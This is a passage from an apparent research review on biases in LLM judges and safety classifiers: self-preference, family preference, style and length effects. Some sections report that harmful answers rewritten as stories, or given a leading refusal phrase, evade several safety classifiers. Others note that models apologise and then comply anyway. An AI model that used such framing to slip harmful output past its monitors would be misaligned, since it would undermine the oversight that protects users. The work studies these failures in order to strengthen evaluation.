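Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct chose its own losing answers 49.8% of the time on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Its self-preference was −0.2 points, so it was essentially guessing.

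Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control and reported a main figure of 89.6%. The abstract describes this as the share of self-preference covered by the results that remained significant, but the introduction describes it as the share that evaluator uncertainty accounts for, which is nearly the opposite. The results table shows that the introduction is correct. It lists the percentage by which the control reduced the score for each of 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The average reduction is 89.6% when two news-summary datasets are left out and 93.5% when all 54 combinations are included.

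The 89.6% figure is slightly too high because it includes reductions of more than 100%, where a judge voted for its own losing answers less often than for other models'. If we average the votes first, the 50 combinations go from 38.8% to 4.8%, which removes about 88% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference.

The remaining self-preference is uneven. The next table gives it in percentage points for the three datasets with checkable answers. An asterisk marks results significantly above zero (p < 0.05).

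| Judge | Maths (MATH-500) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Code (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8* | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3* | 6.6* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 12.9* | 6.9* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4* | 17.1* | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0* | 19.3* | 10.3* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.1 | 7.3* | 6.5* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3* | 9.0* |
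| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4* |

Self-preference remains mainly in the larger Qwen and Llama judges, which reverses Chen and colleagues' conclusion about size. Across all the datasets, 28 of the 54 results remained significant. If no judge had a self-preference, about three would be significant by chance, so at least some judges do have one. However, the individual figures are rough because strong models make few mistakes to test. The 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B on maths, for instance, come from only 20 examples.

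The substitute answers may also be better or worse than the judge's own, since the test requires only that both lost to the same reference. This probably matters most for the two news-summary datasets, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 voted for other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. Many of the substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 in GPT-4's case, and may have been better summaries.

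### Comparing judges on the same family

Family preference needs a different control from self-preference, because the judge isn't scoring its own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) uses four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total, none of them on the judge's own outputs.

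The researchers gave an answer 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and also recorded a tie if the judge changed its mind when the order changed. A family's average is its "support" from that judge. An obvious way to look for family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three, which means reading along that judge's row in a table of judges and generators. The alternative is to read down a column, comparing how much support different judges give the same family:

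| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average for the other families | Gap along the row | Other judges' average for this family | Gap down the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each rated their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did. Along the rows, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge almost perfectly fair because the other judges also favored Qwen's answers (0.544) and rated Yi's low (0.421).

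The algebra shows why the row comparison misleads. Support from judge $j$ for family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the family's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from that particular judge. Both sets of terms average to zero. With four families, the row gap for family $f$ is $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, whereas the column gap is $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, with the family's strength removed. The row gaps had a correlation of 0.95 with a Bradley-Terry estimate of each family's strength, so they were mostly measuring how good the answers were.

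All four column gaps were significantly above zero, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average gap was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), and it was 6.6 when smaller judges from the same families repeated part of the experiment at higher numerical precision. Across 72 ways of running the analysis, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7 points.

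A column gap only compares judges with one another, so a bias that all four share stays hidden in $b_c$. The researchers therefore had people label 400 of the comparisons blind. On 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed and all four judges had usable results, adding the human verdict to a regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. The human verdicts are a noisy control (kappa of 0.48), but the coefficient should have fallen if the effect were a difference in quality.

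The judges also reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the outputs changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Counting these reversals as ties removed any family preference in those pairs from the results. The average gap was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs are unrepresentative because many more came from Qwen than from Gemma.

The choice of judges often changed the winner. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, the panel's verdict differed from that of the balanced four-judge panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference can't account for all of these changes, since even removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

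### Familiar text

One explanation for these preferences is that a judge favours text it can easily predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. In *Who Judges Matters*, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so the typical token in a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge.

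Adding this likelihood advantage to a regression that already controlled for quality, style similarity and length reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Same-family answers had 35% higher odds of support before the addition and 12% higher odds after it. The remaining effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The drop doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this type of regression can change when a variable is added, even if that variable isn't a cause. A third factor could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing, for example if a family's training taught it that a good answer opens with a definition. An experiment would have to vary predictability while keeping quality fixed to separate these explanations. The measurement also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer.

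### Similar errors

A judge may also approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using nine judges and 39 generators on 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges marked written answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. Every model also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate it was and which mistakes it shared with each judge.

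Their similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often two models choose the same option, weighted by their probabilities, and $c_{exp}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. Suppose two models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right. They would agree about 28% of the time by chance. If they agree 50% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.31.

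The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After adjusting for accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and remained statistically significant for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

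This could happen without favouritism. Suppose two generators each answer half the questions correctly, and the judge passes every correct answer. It also passes any wrong answer it would also have given, which is 40% of the first generator's mistakes and 20% of the second's. The judge will report an accuracy of 70% for the first and 60% for the second. Its specificity is 60% for the first and 80% for the second, so it fails the test of invariance even though it favours neither generator.

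But shared mistakes probably don't explain all of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues also ran their swap test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. If judges voted for their own wrong answers only because they believed them, those substitutes should have received as many votes as the judges' own answers. The results were much the same as before, though less precise.

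Belonging to the same family is only one reason models make similar errors. The relationship also held for models outside the judge's family, so choosing a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

### Shared training data

Models from different families can resemble each other if developers train them on the same text. One case is *preference leakage*, a term from *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2026). *Who Judges Matters* describes it as an overlap between the judge and the model that supplied synthetic training data. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a Llama model on answers written by GPT and then use GPT to grade it. GPT would be grading text modelled on its own, even though the two models belong to different families.

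Family preference can affect the gold standard too. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its R1 model. It picked its own answers 53.8% of the time, while the gold panel picked them 49.0% of the time. But DeepSeek-V3 was one of the three gold judges. If it favoured text derived from a DeepSeek model, the 49.0% would be too high and the true self-preference would be larger than 4.8 points.

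In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations, after which the models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The scores before training are less clear, because the paper gives two different pairs under the same model names: 10.5 and 2.1 in one sentence, and 6.1 and 7.6 in another. The first pair probably belongs to the base models and the second to the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Both models scored lower after the shared training than in either pair.

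This result fits the idea that shared training creates a shared preference. If the two models now write alike, each should favour its own answers less when judging them against the other's. But both might favour their shared style over a third model's, which can't be tested by comparing only the two. The experiment is suggestive at best because it covers only two models and one dataset.

### Authorship labels

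Most judges see an answer without its author's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) tests what happens when the prompt includes one, using ten recent models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, rather than writing its own text. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

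Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The ten gaps averaged 0.18 points, and the estimate was still 0.18 after the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. It fell to 0.003 only when they also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The average effect was also not significant in an analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them.

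In the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the selection's true source had no significant effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and most both raised their scores for that label and lowered them for the other.

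The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Judges therefore don't simply give higher scores to anything they believe they wrote. Labels can't explain self-preference in blind evaluations such as *Play Favorites*, but they could matter when a system prompts a model to review and improve "your previous answer".

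The researchers regard the blind result as evidence against familiarity, but I don't think it is. They reason that a judge's own selections should have been familiar to it, because each model's habits of selection were distinct enough for a simple classifier to identify the selector 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so no judge was shown its own wording, and the researchers didn't measure how predictable each selection was to the judge. If self-preference works through predictable wording, it should be weak or absent in this experiment.

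### Null results and the case of Llama

Some studies find no family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, described earlier, found none among its Llama, Qwen and Sarvam judges. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) checked for it in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* because their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The models generated cause-and-effect diagrams from academic papers, and the judge compared each diagram with the source text and the paper authors' own diagram.

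Saklad and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2's scores with Gemini 3 Flash's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two judges' scores differed by 0.128 for diagrams by DeepSeek-R1, 0.114 for those by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.122 for those by QwQ 32B, a Qwen model. The notes to their tables are inconsistent about which judge gave the higher scores, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was either 0.006 to 0.014 points more generous to its own family than to the others, or harsher on it by the same amount. Judging by the spread of scores elsewhere in the paper, a preference much larger than 0.03 is unlikely.

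A detailed rubric and a reference diagram may leave little room for a judge's preference to affect the result, while the judges in *Who Judges Matters* had to choose the better of two answers to an open-ended prompt. This might explain why only one of the studies found a preference, but they also differ in their models, tasks and scales, so it is only a plausible guess.

The results disagree most on Llama, whose judges showed no family preference in *Play Favorites* but a significant one in *Who Judges Matters*. The disagreement is small, because Llama's column gap was only 3.4 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0), the lowest of the four. Absolute scores can easily miss an effect that small, especially when nearly every answer scores above 0.9, but forcing a judge to choose between two answers can reveal it.

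The two studies also differed in the models they tested and how they measured favouritism. *Play Favorites* included only two Llama models, both Llama 3, so its estimate for the Llama family rests on the scores they gave each other. *Play Favorites* measured favouritism against human ratings, while *Who Judges Matters* measured it against the other judges. Llama 3 8B's negative self-preference came largely from one criterion, faithfulness to the source text, on which it gave its own outputs low scores that the human ratings didn't support.

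Self-preference varies within the Llama family, both between versions of a model and between tasks. In Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval comparisons, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points and the instruction-tuned version had 0.2. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B had a self-preference of 23.3 points on general knowledge and none on maths. I would not describe any family as biased or unbiased without naming the version and the task.

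### How far the evidence carries to truth and safety

Most of these judgments concern general quality, but several bear on truthfulness. Goel and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to truthfulness judging, since their judges decided whether answers were correct without an answer key. Roytburg and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and self-preference remained for all three judges they tested on it, at 11.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.3 for Gemma-2-9B. However, the labels came from Chen and colleagues' gold panel of models, so they record which answer the panel preferred rather than which was true. In *Play Favorites*, GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy, than on most other criteria.

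Similar errors and familiar wording should matter much less for SimpleQA, where the grader has the reference answer, than for long answers or questions where the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

There is much less evidence on safety. *Play Favorites* left out potentially harmful prompts. It also reanalysed an older dataset with five criteria, including harmlessness, and found that GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 both favoured their own outputs. However, it combined the criteria and gave no separate result for harmlessness. None of the other studies discussed here tests whether a judge flags harmful responses from its own family less often. They also use general-purpose models as judges, so they don't show whether a specialised classifier like Qwen3Guard inherits the preferences of the model it came from.

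We also can't convert a 6.7-point preference between pairs of answers into an expected error in a harm rate. A safety judge usually applies a cut-off, so the effect depends on how many responses are close to it. Suppose a judge lowers its harm scores by 0.05 for its own family and flags anything above 0.5. If 2% of the family's responses should score between 0.50 and 0.55, the family's reported harm rate will be 2 points too low. On a benchmark full of borderline requests, where 20% of responses should score in that range, the same preference would make the rate 20 points too low.

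## Effects of style, length and tone on scores

A judge can score model families differently without identifying which family wrote an answer. If it penalises long answers and one family writes long answers, that family will score lower, even if its text is no more or less predictable to the judge than other families' text.

### How training produces a house style

Developers shape a model's style mostly in post-training, when they fine-tune it on example answers and then reward it for answers that people prefer, or that a *reward model* predicts people will prefer. If the reward model gives a certain style higher scores, the model being trained will tend to learn that style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models chose the correct answer to a maths problem over an incorrect one. Four of them were 7.5 to 25 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer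 was concise than when it was verbose. The fifth, based on the DeBERTa architecture, had the opposite bias. It was 84% accurate when the correct answer was verbose and 50% accurate when it was concise. Two developers could therefore reward the same correct answers and still end up with models that write at different lengths.

Model families have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. With four smaller open-weight models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it stayed above 91% when the prompt asked for a short paragraph or for plain text without formatting. For the base versions of those four models, which had no post-training, accuracy was 87.3%. Most of that difference seems to come from Llama and Qwen, which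 the classifier told apart 81.7% of the time before post-training and 97.8% after. The other pairs were easy to tell apart even before post-training, so post-training isn't the only source of style.

Current models can both detect and describe these styles. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It and other strong models described GPT as hedging its claims and pointing out gaps in the evidence, Claude as treating opposing views charitably, and Gemini as overusing intensifiers. Models from different developers can also have similar styles. The strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude and noted the same dry wit in both. A judge that favours Claude's style might therefore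 also favour Kimi K3.

### Rewriting answers in another style

The most direct way to test whether style affects a judge is to change an answer's style and keep its content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 answers from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. People had labelled half the answers harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bullet-point list, as formal news and as a story, and people labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' labels. Their labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of answers in every style.

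Four safety classifiers judged all the versions. The story style had the largest effect (counts calculated from the published rates):

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, of 50: original → story | Harmless answers flagged, of 50: original → story | Reported harm rate: original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30% → 17% |
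| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54% → 58% |

With answers in the story style, the share of harmful answers missed rose by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The text of *Know Thy Judge* gives WildGuard's rise as 0.12, but 0.12 is its new rate.) These three judges also flagged fewer harmless answers, so the style made them more lenient overall. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. If one model family answered in stories and another wrote plainly, HarmBench's classifier would make the first look safer and Llama Guard 3 would make it look more dangerous, even if both had the same human labels.

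Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy by one or two answers in 100, which could easily be chance. News style doubled the number of harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier missed, from 6 to 12, and barely affected the other judges. WildGuard's result also comes from a small sample. Its increase is only five answers, and an exact test would give p = 0.06 even if no other verdict on a harmful answer changed.

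The human labels could also miss a real change in harm because they record only whether an answer is harmful. A story could lose some practical detail and still count as harmful, so part of the judges' leniency might be a correct reaction to a milder answer. Coarse labels cause the same problem in a DIF test.

### Apologies and refusal phrases

Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology is a good clue that an answer is safe. A judge that relies on this clue will misjudge a model that apologises and then answers anyway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges for this mistake using 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. Experts had labelled which answer in each pair was safer.

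In their first test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The rest of the copy was unchanged, so the right verdict was a tie. In the second, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how far one model's win rate moved when they added the apology to all its answers. They also ran both tests with answers that another model had made wordier without changing the meaning. Positive numbers mean that the judge favoured the apologetic or wordier version:

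| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology: near-identical pairs | Apology: win-rate shift | Wordiness: near-identical pairs | Wordiness: win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 76 | 12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 48 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
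| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 46 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 40 | 5 | −22 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

This study's headline figure, a bias of up to 98%, comes from the near-identical pairs, where even a faint preference decides the verdict because the answers don't differ in any other way. Between answers from different models, the shift was at most 15 points, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons. Wordiness shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge.

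A judge's agreement with people was a poor predictor of its robustness. Command R Plus was the least affected by apologies but tied for the lowest agreement. If most safe answers in the validation set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will often agree with people.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined the judges into juries that decide by majority vote. The best jury had three members (Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), chosen partly because some of their biases were opposite. It was more robust than most single judges but was still affected by apologies, which nine of the 11 judges favoured. The researchers chose the jury using the same data they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

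### Newer and stronger judges

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the apology test with newer judges, which rated single answers. The experiment added fixed sentences to 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. Adding a refusal phrase before a harmful answer changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The figure was 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no higher than the rate at which those judges changed their verdicts when shown identical text again.

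Additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and ethical reflections, had much smaller effects. They flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Adding a disclaimer made Claude Haiku 4.5 stricter. It flagged ten harmful answers that it had previously missed and cleared none that it had flagged.

The grading prompt affected scores as much as the choice of judge did. GPT-4o-mini's first prompt already included an instruction to judge content and not tone, yet the refusal phrase still had an effect of 19.9%. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore framing and grade only whether specific, actionable harmful content was present, cut that effect to 1.7%.

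None of these judges was a frontier model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strongest judges have the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and found little verbosity bias in any of them (below 0.011). It warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or rubrics.

Formatting appears to bias most judges strongly, though the size of the bias varies by model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The bias, measured as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two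 people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the strongest judges in the study, so capability didn't protect against this bias.

These were judgments of general quality. Bullet points had only a small effect in *Know Thy Judge*, which suggests that formatting may matter less when a safety classifier scores one answer at a time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't find that larger judges were consistently more robust. Newer judges seem less sensitive to length and tone, but a researcher would still need to test the particular judge and prompt.

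The closest experiment on truthfulness is in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, before and after changes to features such as tone, length and claimed authorship. Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them. A model family with a habit that lowers scores could therefore lose more than another family gains from a habit that raises them.

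Judges may also reward an answer for being more informative, apart from its length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges of answers about images favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. The judges were more than 65% accurate on one benchmark, where the less informative answer was correct in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

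### When style is part of the construct

A judge's reaction to style is a bias only if style is irrelevant to what the judge is supposed to measure. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the ideal judgment caused by factors that the rubric doesn't cover. Whether a given sentence is relevant therefore depends on the rubric.

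A warning should lower a judge's harm score only if it makes the answer safer. For example, "never mix these two products, because they release toxic gas" makes bathroom-cleaning advice safer, but "this is for educational purposes only" doesn't make a complete poison recipe any less dangerous. Under a rubric that scores only whether the model complied with the request, neither warning should affect the score.

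Data from Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, show how much the choice can matter. Kanke asked four models to answer claims with rhetorical fallacies, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. Some responses named the fallacy as they used it, or surrounded it with disclaimers that undercut it. Two judge models sorted about 24,000 responses:

| Model | Responses with any fallacy | Responses with a fallacy and no label or disclaimer |
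|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.9% | 68.9% |

The first column is the right measure of compliance, and Claude does slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on it. The second column is a more appropriate measure of manipulation, because presenting a fallacy with a label is closer to teaching than to manipulating, and Claude does much better on it. DeepSeek and Grok also swap places between the columns. Kanke had no human labels to check the judges against, but the two judges agreed on the second column's category 98% of the time.

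Hedging works similarly for truthfulness. If the evidence on a drug is mixed, "it may help" is more truthful than "it helps". When a question has one known answer, a hedge may be irrelevant. For example, "I think it was Wout Weghorst" still counts as correct under SimpleQA's definition. A rubric that rewards well-judged confidence would give some credit for hedging a wrong answer and might deduct some for hedging a right one. It shouldn't reward hedging in general, because *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models' expressions of confidence don't reliably indicate whether they are right.

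Some differences in style between families are real differences in truthfulness. In the news articles that Desai and colleagues collected, GPT tended to flag missing evidence, while Gemini invented named sources and quotations, according to the detectors. A truthfulness judge that scored GPT's articles higher for this reason would be detecting a real difference (impact) rather than showing differential item functioning (DIF).

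The rubric has to state the distinction clearly, and judges have to follow it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gave judges strict and lenient versions of a safety policy, and the change flipped 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed on a rerun of the same prompt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier judge in the study, rewording flipped no more verdicts than rerunning did.

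### What a length control removes

Researchers often adjust scores for length statistically or make every answer the same length. Either method can remove real differences in quality, as correcting the SummEval scores did in the earlier example.

Suppose family F's harmful answers average 400 words and family R's average 200, and the extra words are extra working steps. A fair judge gives F an average harm score of 0.6 and R 0.4. If harm also rises by 0.1 for every 100 words within each family, a regression that controls for length will attribute the whole gap to length. The families will then wrongly appear equally harmful, even though the judge's scores were correct.

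Equalising length has the same problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After the models rewrote their summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won only 57%. Some of the advantage may have been a bias towards length, but longer summaries can also include more of the article. Without human ratings, the study can't show how much of the drop came from each.

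Varying length and completeness separately is safer than varying them together. Soumik used one set of pairs in which the longer answer was padded and another in which the shorter answer was cut off. With the padded pairs, three judges preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. With the cut-off pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A blanket penalty for length would have reduced the judges' correct preference for complete answers as well as their bias toward padding.

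### From a sensitive judge to a gap between families

Rewriting an answer shows that a judge reacts to a style. It doesn't show that the judge misranks families, which also depends on how often each family uses that style. Suppose a style lowers a safety judge's sensitivity by $d$, and that it appears in a share $p_F$ of family F's harmful answers and $p_R$ of family R's. The difference in sensitivity is then

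$$\text{Sensitivity}_R - \text{Sensitivity}_F = d\,(p_F - p_R)$$

For stories and HarmBench's classifier, $d$ is 0.24. If F told a story in 10% of its harmful answers and R in 2%, the judge's sensitivity would differ by about 2 percentage points between them, and it wouldn't differ if both told stories equally often. The 15-point shift for apologies comes from adding an apology to every answer by one model. If two families differed by 20 points in how often they apologised before complying, the shift would be closer to 3 points.

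These shares depend on how much model families differ in the features that affect judges' scores, and there is less evidence on this than on the accuracy of authorship classifiers. Classifier accuracy doesn't provide the shares, because a classifier can identify Claude partly from the spaces around its dashes, which may have no effect on a safety score.

Some of these differences appear large in Kanke's data. Claude's responses averaged 493 tokens and Grok's 65. Nearly half of Claude's responses that contained a fallacy also had disclaimers that undercut it, compared with about 4% for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and less than 1% for Grok. If we apply GPT-4o-mini's 2.1% flip rate for tone to the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5, the difference in sensitivity is only about 0.9 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, since requests for fallacies are unusual and Claude's disclaimers differ from the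 sentences Zhou and colleagues added. Still, it suggests that a large difference in style can have a small effect on scores if the judge is fairly robust.

The formula also assumes that a style has the same effect on every family's answers, which may be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the refusal phrase flipped 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful answers by Vicuna-13B and 26% for Llama 2 7B, but only 8% for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The phrase was identical each time, so something else in the answers made the verdicts more likely to flip. That may not have been style, because the flips were also concentrated in certain topics, such as disinformation and sexual content, and never occurred for malware.

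## Safety judges: error rates by generating model

To show how often a safety judge errs on the text each model normally writes, a study needs human labels for responses from several models and a separate error rate for each model. Few studies report both, and rewriting experiments can't show these error rates.

### The March 2026 audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closest. The study collected responses from Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B to 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark with its own safety classifier. It sent the requests as written and also used several published methods for getting past a model's refusals. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses that it had flagged as harmful. Four other judges then scored the labelled responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's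 classifier.

To compare accuracies, the researchers drew a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of generator and elicitation method. Guessing would be right half the time. On responses to direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Averaged over judges and methods, judgments were slightly less accurate for the smaller generators than for the larger ones.

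*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a balanced set, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the classifier's J is −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. ΔJ is the difference between a judge's J on two generators, which here is 0.26 (Gemma minus Llama).

The 13-point gap in accuracy is quite uncertain. The balanced set has about 137 responses per combination, so the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 25 points, even if the responses are independent. The researchers also chose these two figures from a larger grid because one was low and the other high. The 45% accuracy isn't clearly worse than guessing.

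A ΔJ of zero wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each give harmful responses half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge labels 46% of the first system's responses harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. J is 0.6 for both, but most of the judge's errors are missed harm on the first system and false alarms on the second.

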